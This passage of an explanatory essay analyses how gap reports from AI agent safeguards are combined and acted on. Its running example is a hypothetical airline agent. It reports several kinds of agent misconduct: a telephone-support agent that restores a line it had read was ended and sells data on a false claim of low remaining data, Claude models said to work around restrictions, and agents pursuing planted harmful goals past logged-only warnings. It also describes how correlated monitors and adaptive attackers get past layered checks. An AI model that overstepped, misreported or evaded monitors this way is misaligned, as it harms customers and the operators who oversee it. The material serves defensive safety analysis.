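The perfect score follows largely from the design, since the second check overwrites every altered field with the reference copy. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that if an attacker replaces that copy, ContractGuard will restore the attacker's version. An accidental error in the copy could do similar damage. Suppose the trusted declaration for the airline's cancellation tool omits the $700 refund that the tool also issues. The signature would be valid and the copy would match, so the first two checks would pass. The third might detect the refund, but only after the payment had gone out.

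ContractGuard cannot undo an effect of that kind, so the researchers recommend a trial run, a restricted environment or human confirmation before any irreversible action. The third check is also easier in their benchmark than it would be at the airline. In the benchmark, each effect is a label in a simple model, so the software can always read what a tool did. A real airline would have to find out from something like the payment company's statement.

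### Requirements nobody wrote down

All of these tests need a source of right answers, such as a schema, an expected decision or a trusted declaration. None of those sources can supply a requirement that nobody has thought of. For example, the airline has no clause about refunds to a card other than the one used to pay, so the gate allows these refunds, and its report could still be correct about all six clauses.

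Generating more test cases does not help. Shaw's 1,360 generated cases had no expected results, so they could show that two interception points disagreed, but not that all four had allowed something they should have refused. A kernel record or a payment statement is slightly better, because it shows what happened whether or not a rule covers it. An accountant might notice several refunds on the statement to a card that had never paid for a ticket. The accountant would still have to recognise this as a problem, because comparing the statement with the policy would not reveal it.

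Customer complaints and incidents at other airlines can reveal missing clauses in the same way. The airline could also use the method that Weng and colleagues applied to code, by asking someone who has never read its policy to write one from a description of the agent's job. Any clause that appears only in the new version would be worth discussing, although both writers can easily overlook the same thing.

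Once the airline adds a clause about cards, the gate's report should list the clause as unenforced until someone writes and tests a rule for it. The report will then show four gaps instead of three, even though the gate is no weaker. For the same reason, a manager who compares two suppliers by how many gaps they report may end up choosing the one with the shorter policy.

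## How should gap reports from several layers be combined?

The simplest method is to look for clauses that every layer leaves out. If E₁, E₂ and E₃ are the sets of clauses that three layers cover, the joint residual is the intersection of their separate residuals:

joint residual = (R \ E₁) ∩ (R \ E₂) ∩ (R \ E₃)

For the airline, the lists look like this:

| Layer | Clauses it covers | Residual |
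|---|---|---|
| Tool gate | C1, C2, C3 | C4, C5, C6 |
| Output classifier | C5 | C1, C2, C3, C4, C6 |
| Daily audit | C4 | C1, C2, C3, C5, C6 |

Only C6 is in all three residuals, so the combined report would contain one gap. If the airline also trained its classifier to block misleading statements, again testing it only on English, the combined report would contain no gaps. A manager could then reasonably conclude that the airline enforces its whole policy.

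### What the intersection hides

The airline would still have problems with several of those clauses. No layer ensures that the fare records that C3 relies on are correct, the audit finds a missing confirmation only after the fact, and the classifier's tests cover only English.

Stricter lists would fix only part of this. Because an audit doesn't prevent lapses, the airline could remove C4 from the audit's list, which would return C4 to the joint residual. But C4 and C6 would then look the same in the combined report, even though staff learn of each C4 lapse within a day and nobody checks C6.

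The intersection can also report a gap that does not exist. Suppose the airline serves customers only in English and Portuguese, and staff check every outgoing message in Portuguese. The classifier covers only English and the staff cover only Portuguese, so both list C5 as a gap. C5 is then in every residual, although the two together cover every message. Splitting C5 by language before combining the reports avoids this error.

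A more useful combined report lists, for each clause, what kind of claim a layer makes, how far the claim extends, and which assumptions remain open:

| Clause | Kind of claim | Scope | Open assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Prevents | Changes and refunds that pass through the gate | The identification record is genuine |
| C2 | Prevents | Each refund above $500, taken alone | A manager entered the approval, and nobody splits a refund |
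| C3 | Prevents | Fares recorded as non-refundable | Records match tickets, and every payment tool uses the gate |
| C4 | Detects within a day | Changes in the booking database | Someone reads the list and sends what is missing |
| C5, English | Prevents, with some misses | Text of outgoing messages | The test messages resemble real ones |
| C5, other languages | Untested | Text of outgoing messages | The classifier works as well as it does in English |
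| C6 | None | None | None |

Every clause in this table that has prevention also has an entry in the last column, so all of the airline's enforcement claims are conditional. The combined report should keep each condition until some layer is responsible for it, just as BGP's Partial bit stays on once a router has set it.

### Assumptions and guarantees

Engineers can track these conditions formally with assume-guarantee contracts. Each contract pairs an assumption A about a component's surroundings with a guarantee G that the component must provide only as long as A holds.

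When two components work together, each one's guarantee can satisfy the other's assumption. The airline's gate guarantees C3 if the fare records match the tickets. Suppose the airline adds a program that compares each new ticket with its record before anyone can refund it. The program guarantees that they match, so the gate's assumption is no longer open. But the program has its own assumption, that it can read tickets from every seller, including the partner whose fares clerks type in by hand. Combining contracts often replaces one open assumption with another, which is useful if the new one is easier to check.

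The reverse problem is to work out what is still missing. In 2018, Íncer Romeo, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and colleagues, in *Quotient for Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, gave the first general formula for this. They start with a contract (A, G) for the whole system and a contract (A₁, G₁) for one component. The quotient is the least demanding contract that the rest of the system must meet:

the rest may assume: A and G₁
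the rest must guarantee: G and A₁, whenever A and G₁ hold

The rest of the system may assume that the component meets its guarantee, but it must meet the whole system's guarantee and keep the component's assumption true. Under any weaker contract, the whole system's guarantee would not follow.

For C3, the whole system must never refund a non-refundable ticket. The gate guarantees this if the records match the tickets and every refund passes through the gate. The quotient therefore requires the rest of the airline to ensure both conditions, so the gate's open assumptions become work for the people who maintain the records and those who add tools. Railway suppliers pass on conditions in a similar way, but an engineer has to think of each one, whereas the formula derives them from the contracts.

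The gate contributes nothing toward C6, so the quotient is C6 itself. This result is correct, but it doesn't show that anyone can build a component that satisfies C6.

A quotient also relies completely on the component it starts from. If the gate crashes and fails open, a forbidden refund can go out even though every other component has met its contract. Íncer Romeo and colleagues define a "lower quotient" for a more cautious design, in which the rest of the system must keep its guarantees even when the component fails. At the airline, the payment company would have to refuse refunds on non-refundable tickets itself. This takes more work, so it makes most sense for irreversible harm.

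### A robot controller chosen by a language model

In *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026) used the quotient to write a design task for a language model. A simulated warehouse robot had to reach a dock while staying at least 0.40 metres from a worker crossing its path. The robot's perception, localisation and drive systems were fixed, and the model had to supply the controller that set its speed and turning rate.

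The fixed systems relied on assumptions about the controller. Perception, for example, located people accurately only if the robot turned slowly while someone was in view. A controller could therefore satisfy the mission description and still make the robot unsafe by turning it too fast.

The researchers tested 384 possible designs against two requirements. The first described only the mission and was tested with ideal neighbouring systems. 112 designs met it, but 88 of these broke the safety requirement when the neighbouring systems were as inaccurate as their contracts allowed. The second requirement was derived from the quotient. Only 12 designs met it, and all were safe, but it was overcautious because it ruled out at least 12 of the 24 safe designs that met the first.

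Ordinary testing didn't reveal the problem in one of the 88 unsafe designs, which kept its distance from the worker in all 30 standard simulations. The researchers then looked for a situation that put the neighbouring systems near their limits, and the same design broke the distance rule in 6 of 22 runs, once coming within 0.14 metres of the worker. The airline would miss problems in the same way if it tested its gate only with correct fare records.

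It is less clear how much of the benefit came from the formula. The language model never wrote an acceptable controller from scratch and had to choose from a menu. It also chose a safe design when a task in plain English listed all the neighbouring systems' limits. That was a single choice, but it suggests that telling the designer about the assumptions may matter more than deriving them mathematically. The formula's clearer advantage is that the requirement can be recalculated whenever a neighbouring system's contract changes.

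### Layers that rely on each other

Two layers can each make a true claim that depends on the other and still leave a clause unenforced. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) demonstrates this with two small programs. The variables c and d both start at 0, and one program repeatedly copies d into c while the other copies c into d.

Each program can guarantee that its value stays at 0 as long as the other's does, and together these guarantees keep both values at 0. Each can also guarantee that its value will eventually become 1 if the other's does. Both guarantees hold, but neither value ever changes.

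Staying at 0 is a safety property, like C3, so the first program to change its value would violate its guarantee while the other program's guarantee still held. "Eventually 1" has no such first violation, because both programs can wait forever. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) note that proofs in which assumptions and guarantees depend on each other are a known source of false conclusions.

C4 could fail this way if the booking tool waits to send a confirmation until the mail system has opened a file for the change, while the mail system waits to open a file until the booking tool has sent something. Each team could honestly report that C4 is covered as long as the other system does its part, but no customer would ever get a confirmation. A time limit in either system, after which it acts anyway, would fix this.

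Clauses that forbid something are safer, but they can still fail. The gate might pass large refunds because it relies on the payment software to check for approval, while the payment software skips the check because it relies on the gate. An unapproved refund then breaks both promises at the same time. Abadi and Lamport's argument does not apply here, because it requires each component to keep its promise until after the other has failed.

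### Three probabilistic contracts in a row

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose a chain of contracts for agents based on language models. Theirs is a position paper with no experiments. It has three layers, and the guarantee of each supplies the assumption of the next:

- The user layer checks a plan against the user's intentions and the policy, before the agent observes its surroundings.
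- The operational layer checks whether current conditions are ones in which the agent may act.
- The functional layer controls the agent's movements while it acts.

In their example, a care-home robot has to visit three rooms. The user layer rejects a plan to enter a room during rest hours. The operational layer blocks a room where a medical procedure is under way, and the functional layer stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

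The case for checking at several stages is convincing, because no check can use facts that do not exist yet. The claim that three layers are "structurally required" is weaker. A single component that performed the checks in three steps would, on the paper's account, still count as three layers with hidden boundaries, so it is hard to see what a counterexample would be. The functional layer would also have nothing to control in an airline agent, which has no moving parts.

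Each contract holds only with some probability, and the system is safe if all three hold. The paper's illustrative figures are 95%, 90% and 92%. It then calculates the probability that the system is safe in four ways:

| Calculation | What the paper calls it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the three failure rates from 1 | Lower bound | 0.770 |
| Add back the overlap between each pair of failures | Lower bound | 0.830 |
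| Also subtract the overlap of all three | Exact | 0.826 |
| Multiply each layer's success rate, given that earlier layers succeeded | Exact | 0.857 |

The first result is correct and doesn't assume independence. The failure rates of 5%, 10% and 8% add up to 23%, which leaves at least 77%. The second result can't be a lower bound, because it is higher than the exact value below it. It is an upper bound, because adding back the pairs removes the cases where all three layers fail from the failure total.

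The two "exact" results also contradict each other. The last calculation implies that the first two layers both succeed 89.3% of the time (0.95 × 0.94), while the 2% overlap in the other calculations implies 87%. These numbers only illustrate the method, so the errors do not undermine the proposed design. However, an operator who used the second formula as a guaranteed minimum would overstate the system's safety.

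### Huang's ledger

Contracts can connect claims, but an operator also has to decide whether the evidence for each claim is good enough. Huang, whose results on what a check can decide appeared earlier, proposes a ledger for this. Each entry names a system, a requirement, the situations in which the requirement applies, and the standard of evidence it has to meet. There are three standards:

- Exact: the requirement holds in every run, under stated assumptions.
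- Suite: a named set of test runs includes enough cases where the requirement applies, and none of them violates it.
- Risk: the probability of a violation is below a set limit, with a stated level of confidence, for a named distribution of runs.

The ledger then gives each requirement one of three statuses:

- Established: the evidence concerns the right system and meets the standard.
- Addressed but not established: a method in use could provide the evidence, but the evidence is missing or falls short. The ledger gives the reason, such as a known violation, too few relevant cases or an unresolved assumption.
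- Unaddressed: no method in use could provide the evidence.

At the airline, C5 in Portuguese is addressed but not established, because the classifier scores Portuguese messages but nobody has tested it on them. C6 is unaddressed. The airline therefore needs a test for C5 and a new check for C6. The intersection of residuals would not show this difference.

Huang's Proposition 4 states what this bookkeeping can guarantee. A program can work out every status if the list of requirements is finite and the rules for combining evidence are fixed. An "established" entry is reliable if the evidence and assumptions behind it are. Adding a method never increases the number of unaddressed requirements, as long as the list stays the same. It can increase the number that are addressed but not established, for example if the airline buys a tool to check C6 and has not tested it yet.

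### What 456 telephone-support runs established

Huang tried the ledger on 456 recorded runs of a telephone-support agent, covering 114 tasks with four attempts each. The methods were simplified versions of published ones, and Huang added them one at a time:

| Method | What it looks for | Total runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | A wrong final outcome | 231 |
| Rule checker | Violations of 19 rules from the company's policy | 391 |
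| Support check | Data top-ups and claims of success that the agent's own findings do not support | 401 |
| Warning monitor | Patterns that resemble failed runs | 407 |
| Gate | Attempts to restore a line after a record has shown an ended contract | 407 |

In one run, the agent read that a line's contract had ended, restored the line anyway and received full marks from the benchmark. The rule checker caught this. In another, the agent twice read that a customer had used only 8.7 of 15 gigabytes and told the customer that there was plenty left. It then sold the customer more data. The sale broke none of the rules, but the support check flagged it.

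The gate flagged no additional runs, but it provided stronger evidence. If every restoration passes through the gate, a system with the gate has an exact guarantee that the ban on restoring those lines holds. The original system broke the ban 30 times. The ledger lists these results separately because evidence about one system does not apply to the other.

No method flagged the remaining 49 runs, but this is not evidence that they complied with the policy, since they may contain failures that none of the methods checks for. The number also depends on which rules are counted. Huang excluded a twentieth rule from the totals, a formatting rule that forbids the agent to write text and call a tool in the same message. The agent broke it in 452 runs, so including it would have left at most four runs unflagged.

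The final ledger lists seven of the 20 rules as established on this set of runs. The other 13 each had at least one violation. Huang used no method that could put an upper limit on the probability of breaking the policy in real use, so that probability is unaddressed. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so the numbers are more useful for showing how the ledger works than for judging current agents.

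### Adding up the risks

Suppose the airline has evidence that at most 2% of conversations violate C2 and at most 3% violate C5. Huang's Proposition 6 allows it to add these limits:

P(C2 or C5 violated) ≤ 2% + 3% = 5%

This holds however the violations are related. The total can reach 5% if they never happen in the same conversation, and is at most 3% if every conversation that violates C2 also violates C5. Assuming independence would lower the 5% only to 4.94%, and the airline might not be able to defend that assumption.

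The uncertainty adds up too. If two limits each have 95% confidence, the combined limit has at least 90%. An exact guarantee adds zero to the risk as long as its assumptions hold, but test runs without violations don't justify adding zero, because they give no limit on violations in real use unless there is reason to think the tests are representative.

Proposition 5 concerns violations that a test doesn't count. Let F be a run that fails the test, V a run that violates the policy, and B a run that violates the policy but passes the test. Every violation either fails the test or passes it, so:

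P(V) ≤ P(F) + P(B)

Even if the airline knows that at most 4% of conversations fail its test, it must also estimate B to get a useful limit on violations, for instance by having staff read a sample of conversations that passed. If B is at most 6%, at most 10% of conversations violate the policy. B was large in Huang's data, where 160 of the 225 runs that passed the benchmark broke at least one of the 19 rules. Running the same benchmark more often would not have revealed these violations.

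### When several layers check the same clause

Risks from different clauses can be added. When several layers check the same clause, a violation gets through only if all of them miss it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual calculation, which multiplies the miss rates and is correct only if the layers fail independently. In that case, two classifiers that each miss 10% of disclosures would together miss 1%. If they miss exactly the same disclosures, the pair still misses 10%.

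Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for the cases in between. With miss rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between the misses:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For two classifiers at 10%, this is 1% + 9% × ρ. A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%, more than five times the 1% for independent classifiers.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that shared failures make their calculations too pessimistic. That can be true for a chain in which every layer has to work, but the opposite is true for backups. These are the results for two layers that each fail 10% of the time:

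| Arrangement | Independent failures | Failures always together |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: harm if either layer fails | 19% | 10% |
| Backup: harm only if both layers fail | 1% | 10% |

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measures how often real checks on agents fail together. The study used 560 actions that a gate should block, such as deleting a production database. Some checks were language models acting as judges, and another was a set of 174 rules that searched each action's text for dangerous patterns.

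| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint rate if independent | Measured joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Pattern rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers. If g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates:

effective layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

The two judges count as about 1.3 layers, while the rules and the judge count as about 2.1. An operator who chose the second layer by its miss rate alone would have picked a second judge and ended up with a worse combination.

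Improving one layer may not improve the combination. Yang added rules for cloud services, which reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth. No combination of the rule layer with three judges caught anything more, because the judges had already caught the actions that the new rules caught.

Some of the judges' shared misses may come from actions that are hard for anyone to classify. Depending on the method, Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the judges' correlation to this difficulty. The cause of the misses doesn't change the risk, but it affects the remedy. A judge from another company might correct a blind spot in one model, but it would not help with an action whose text lacks the facts needed to classify it.

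The good result for mixed layers may not hold elsewhere. Developers had tuned the pattern rules on some of the actions used in the test. On an outside collection where every layer missed most cases, the mixed pairs were only about halfway to independence. Also, nobody was trying to evade the checks, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around the same language model, and their tests included an attacker who adapted to the defences. They compared the combined system with estimates based on measuring each safeguard alone. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, the estimates understated how often attacks succeeded. The estimated rate of wrongly refused harmless requests was also too low, at 60% compared with an actual rate of 83%.

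*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that AI developers need several layers because no single technique is safe enough. These measurements support using different kinds of layers, but they don't justify multiplying the layers' separate miss rates. For C5, they are another reason to restrict the agent's access to customer records before adding a second classifier trained on similar English messages.

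### Rules for combining reports

1. Split each clause until every part has one scope, such as one language or one set of tools. Then list every layer's claim about that part, and keep prevention separate from detection.
2. Keep an assumption open until a named layer guarantees it. Trace what that layer relies on in turn, and treat any loop as a gap until someone shows that it is harmless.
3. Treat "sent to a human" as a claim with its own assumption, which is that someone reviews the case in time. In Yang's study, counting such cases as misses instead of catches reversed five conclusions.
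4. Attach every result to the exact system that produced it. One of Yang's judges ran on a different model version from the one requested in 50 of 112 batches. If the version changes, mark the result as "not established" until someone repeats the test.
5. Add upper limits on risk across different clauses. For two layers on the same clause, use the lower of their miss rates until someone has tested both together. Two classifiers at 10% therefore count as 10%, not 1%.
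6. Count sources that share labels or records as one witness. Huang's warning monitor agreed with the benchmark on 161 failures, when chance would have produced about 93, but it had learned from the benchmark's own labels. It flagged none of the 30 forbidden restorations.
7. Report runs that no method flagged as "nothing found", along with what the methods looked for, and never add them to the number of compliant runs.

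## Who should see a gap report, and what makes them act on it?

Even a combined report that tracks every open condition correctly changes nothing unless a person or program responds to it, as the hazards left open in the Nimrod safety case showed. Software can fail to respond as easily as people can, and its failures are easier to measure.

### Warnings that a program logs and ignores

Many agents check their own plans. A language model proposes actions, the same model or another one critiques them, and a program called the controller decides whether to continue. Wang (*Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, 2026) examined five common agent designs and toolkits, including AutoGen and LangChain, and found that all five treat the critique as advice. When the critiquing model marks a plan as unsafe, the controller logs the warning and continues. Wang calls this the "enforcement gap". Developers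 added the critique to make agents better at their tasks, not to stop attacks.

To measure the effect, Wang planted a harmful step in the agents' plans and varied only whether a warning stopped the run, keeping the auditor and the planted goals the same. The main test used 50 tasks in areas such as e-mail, file management and personal finance. The table shows how often the harmful goal was achieved.

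| Model | Warning only logged | Warning stops the run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.7% | 0.0% |
| Grok-4.3 | 41.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.7% | 0.0% |
| Grok-4 | 26.4% | 0.9% |
| Separate pool that includes open-weight models | 48.3% | 10.8% |

In the pool, making the warning binding prevented about 78% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, without any improvement in detection. For each of the five named models, it wrongly stopped at most 2% of harmless tasks.

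Wang's theory fits these results less well than the paper suggests. If d is the chance that the audit flags an attack and e is the chance that the controller then halts, the paper gives this limit:

attack success ≥ 1 − d × e

Wang estimates d at about 0.71 and takes e to be almost zero when warnings are only logged. The formula then predicts that nearly every attack will succeed, but fewer than half did. With binding warnings, e is 1 and the formula predicts that at least 29% of attacks will succeed, but 10.8% did. Wang attributes the first mismatch to agents that stopped on their own. The second may be because the audit runs again after each revision, which gives it several chances to catch the same attack. The comparison in the table doesn't depend on the formula and is much better evidence.

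Some attacks still succeeded because the auditor missed them or because the controller could not interpret the warning, for example when the auditor hedged or ignored the required format. On a larger set of 200 tasks, attacks on Grok-4.3 succeeded 31.7% of the time even with binding warnings. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 47.3% for Grok-4 and 2.5% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Wang trained a small model to interpret ambiguous warnings, which reduced attack success on those cases from 15.0% with fixed rules to 0.71%. The rate was 2.63% for an untrained model with a suitable prompt. But for one type of ambiguous warning, the trained model also stopped every harmless task.

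An easier remedy is to make the auditor choose from a short list of values and to treat any other reply as a warning. The list for the airline's classifier would include the "language not covered" value suggested earlier. If the software that sends messages ignored that value, the Portuguese messages would still go out as before, and only the log would be more accurate.

### Approvals that leave the gap open

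An operator may reasonably approve something with a known gap instead of stopping. But the next person who reads the record may see "approved" and assume that someone has closed the gap.

Canale (2026), in *The Last Human Gate*, proposes a rule that a conditional approval must keep the underlying finding open until separate evidence shows that someone has resolved it. The paper examines the reviews large companies carry out before they buy or launch software, and tests AI models as reviewers on 300 invented projects.

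One of these, Project Falcon, is a personnel website for 1,000 users. The reviewing model found that the runbook, the site's operating instructions, was still a draft. The model used its authority to approve the project anyway, on condition that someone approve the runbook before launch. The software recorded the approval but left the finding unresolved, and the model's final review kept the finding and the required action. Later reviewers could therefore see that the project was allowed to proceed and that the runbook was unfinished.

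At the airline, a manager might let the agent serve Portuguese-speaking customers for a month if staff read every message before it goes out. C5 should stay listed as untested in Portuguese until someone tests it on Portuguese messages, even if the manager has signed off and the month passes without complaints.

An approval should not take effect just because a reviewer requests it. In Canale's tests, separate software checked whether the reviewer was allowed to accept each finding. It rejected 466 of the 864 approval requests from Gemini 3.8 Flash, 40 of 394 from GPT-5.6 Luna and 14 of 216 from DeepSeek v4.1 Flash. On one project, a request left out an open finding, and another included a finding that nobody was allowed to accept.

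The benchmark checks only that a condition is not blank, so "take care" would pass. It also does not follow a project long enough to show whether anyone finishes the runbook. Canale suggests, but does not run, a test that would help with the second problem. The test would follow one open condition through every later review and confirm that its status changes only when the required evidence arrives.

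### Choosing a response

An operator who learns of a gap has five main options.

| Response | Example at the airline | Suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Block a refund when the gate can't read the fare record | Harm that is hard to undo | Customers lose a service they are entitled to |
| Narrow the task | Let the agent answer general questions in Portuguese but not open bookings | Gaps that affect a separable part of the work | The agent reaches the same data through another tool |
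| Send to another check | Translate Portuguese messages and run the English classifier on them | Gaps that the other check does not share | The translation loses the detail that mattered |
| Ask a person | Have staff approve each Portuguese message | Low volumes and clauses that need judgement | Delay, or approval without reading |
| Accept and record | Send a late confirmation when the audit finds one missing | Small harms that someone can correct | Nobody looks at the gap again |

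Canale's reviewers have similar options. They can reject a project, return it for changes, suspend it until something else is ready, approve it with conditions, or approve it outright. Outright approval is a poor response to a known gap because it leaves no record that anyone considered the gap. An accepted gap should have an owner and a review date.

Narrowing the task is probably underused. An agent that can't open bookings in Portuguese conversations can't disclose booking details in them, whether or not anyone reads the gap report. The other responses all depend on a check or a person working correctly each time.

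Asking a person takes a lot of staff time to do well. Canale gives an example in which people keep only 20% of cases, but those cases take twice as long as the average, so they account for 40% of the original work. If each one now takes 50% longer, perhaps because staff first have to work out what the agent has done, they account for 60%. An airline that had planned its staffing around 20% would soon have a long queue, and its staff would be under pressure to approve messages without reading them.

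The operator should also decide in advance what happens if nobody responds. If a held message goes out automatically after an hour, the system fails open, like many of the defaults described earlier. That may be acceptable for a question about luggage but not for a message containing passport details.

### What people do with frequent warnings

People who receive many warnings tend to stop reading them, which is called alert fatigue. Some of the best evidence comes from hospitals. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts about prescriptions. Many overrides are justified, because an alert may describe a risk the doctor already knows about. But a doctor who has correctly dismissed 50 alerts in a row may dismiss the next one out of habit.

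A gap report could easily cause the same problem. Suppose the agent sends 2,000 messages a day, four of which mislead customers about their rights. If every message carries the warning "C6 not checked", staff have to read 500 messages for each one that needs correcting. If the airline holds only the 200 messages about refunds and compensation, as suggested earlier, and those include three of the four misleading ones, staff read about 67 for each one that needs correcting. They miss one misleading message a day, but they are much more likely to read the other three properly.

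A warning that appears on every message contains no information about any particular message. It belongs in the standing report, where someone can decide once what to do about it. A warning on a single message should appear only for something unusual, such as an attachment the classifier could not open, and should include instructions on what the reader should do differently.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

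Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the people who make it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Volunteers estimated the value of the coins in a jar, and advisers with a better view of the jar suggested a figure to them.

When the advisers earned more if the volunteer was accurate, they suggested about $16 on average. When they earned more if the volunteer guessed high, they suggested about $20 if the volunteer did not know about this incentive and about $24 if the volunteer did. The volunteers who knew discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than those who did not know.

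The researchers suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount their advice, and because they feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned.

The result for the volunteers applies only partly to gap reports. Someone who learns that an adviser benefits from high guesses still doesn't know how much to subtract, whereas an operator who learns that a classifier covers only English knows exactly which messages to hold. A vague report, such as "Performance may vary in other languages", leaves the operator in much the same position as the volunteers.

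The result for the advisers is more worrying. A company that discloses the limits of its classifier might feel less obliged to fix them. Its managers could reasonably say that customers had been warned and spend the money on something else. No experiment on suppliers of AI safeguards has tested this, so the risk is plausible but not established.

*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) later found a more encouraging effect. When advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, those who would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it. This suggests telling suppliers, while they are still deciding which gaps to close, that they will have to publish any that remain. Conditions like those in railway safety cases would also help, because customers who must act on each gap have a reason to choose a supplier with fewer.

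### Does a gap report help attackers?

A list of unenforced requirements could help someone who wants to break them. If the airline publishes that its classifier covers only English, a person looking for another customer's data will know to ask in another language. Finding this out without the report would take some effort, and the airline might notice the attempts. Some gaps take months to close, and a published report could help attackers until they are closed.

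The usual reply is a principle of computer security called open design. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) argue that a protection mechanism should depend on the secrecy of something smaller and easier to protect than its design, such as a password or key. Openness also lets more people review the design, and a widely used design is unlikely to stay secret anyway.

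This reply is convincing for the airline's language gap. Anyone can find the gap by writing to the agent in Portuguese, so keeping it secret would mostly hide it from the staff and customers who could work around it. Attackers also don't depend on published lists. In Wang's tests, an attacker who could adapt to the defences often got past even the strongest one.

But the principle does not justify publishing everything. It applies to designs that are meant to withstand inspection, and a gap is a place where the design does not. An outsider would struggle to discover that a particular partner's fares are often recorded as refundable, and the airline could correct those records within days. It should correct them before publishing the gap. Software companies already handle many security flaws this way, privately notifying those who can fix the flaw and publishing it later.

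For each gap, the airline can ask how easily an attacker could find it without help, how soon someone can close it, and who could protect themselves if they knew about it. Secrecy makes the most sense when a gap is hard to find and quick to close, and customers can do nothing about it.

It may be better not to show the gap report to the agent itself. An attacker who has taken control of an agent can use anything in its prompt, and Claude models have worked around restrictions even when no attacker was involved. The agent needs to know that large refunds require a manager, but it doesn't need a list of tools that bypass the gate. That list should go to the software and people around the agent.

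### Different detail for different readers

Most of the conflict between openness and secrecy disappears if each reader receives only the detail they can use.

| Reader | What the report should contain | Example for C5 |
|---|---|---|
| Other layers | One fixed value for each event | "Language not covered" |
| Operator | Every gap, with its assumptions, owner and deadline | Portuguese is untested, and the support team reads those messages until testing is finished |
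| Outside assessor | The operator's list, plus test results and incidents, in confidence | Miss rates by language, with the messages that got through |
| Public | Which requirements have no working control, and whether anything has been left out | "Our automatic privacy check works only in English. Staff check messages in other languages." |

The public version is short but useful, because a customer who reads it might decide not to type a passport number into the chat.

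Sharing a gap report with more readers also gives attackers more places to steal it from. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes two security incidents of its own. In March 2026, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up substantial charges. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but an organisation that holds several developers' gap reports would be an attractive target.

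Versions of a report with different levels of detail can also give different impressions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes this happening with an Anthropic report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In the public version, from August, Anthropic put the speedup at less than a factor of two. In the confidential version, it was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

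The difference between 1.97 and "less than two" is small, but the public version left out most of the doubt. A shorter report can omit evidence and technical detail without harm, but it should express the same confidence as the full one. An assessor who has both versions is well placed to check this.

### What outside assessors can publish

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It wants outside evaluators to examine this information and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices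 with company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication.

The first results show how much a right to redact can matter. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their most general conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. The argument from open design does not apply to that aim, because it concerns hiding weaknesses from attackers.

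METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which is a gap report about the assessment itself. Readers cannot check the missing evidence, but they know that it exists and how much depends on it.

In November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay is reasonable while the company closes a gap, as long as the delay has an end date.

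Neither arrangement is known to require the company to give assessors a list of its unenforced requirements. Assessors may find gaps, but only if they know where to look. OpenAI's safety case guidelines, with their independent dissent reports, come closer, but they apply inside the company.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the broader concern that companies rarely make structured claims about safety that anyone could verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might undermine human control. A private assessment therefore depends heavily on the assessor's judgement, and other researchers cannot use it to develop better standards. A list of requirements with the evidence for each would give assessors something definite to check, though it would help less in assessing the risk to human control.

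### What disclosure laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the most direct attempt so far to make AI developers publish safety information. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning behind it. Developers have most of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and it gives public bodies the power to verify developers' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

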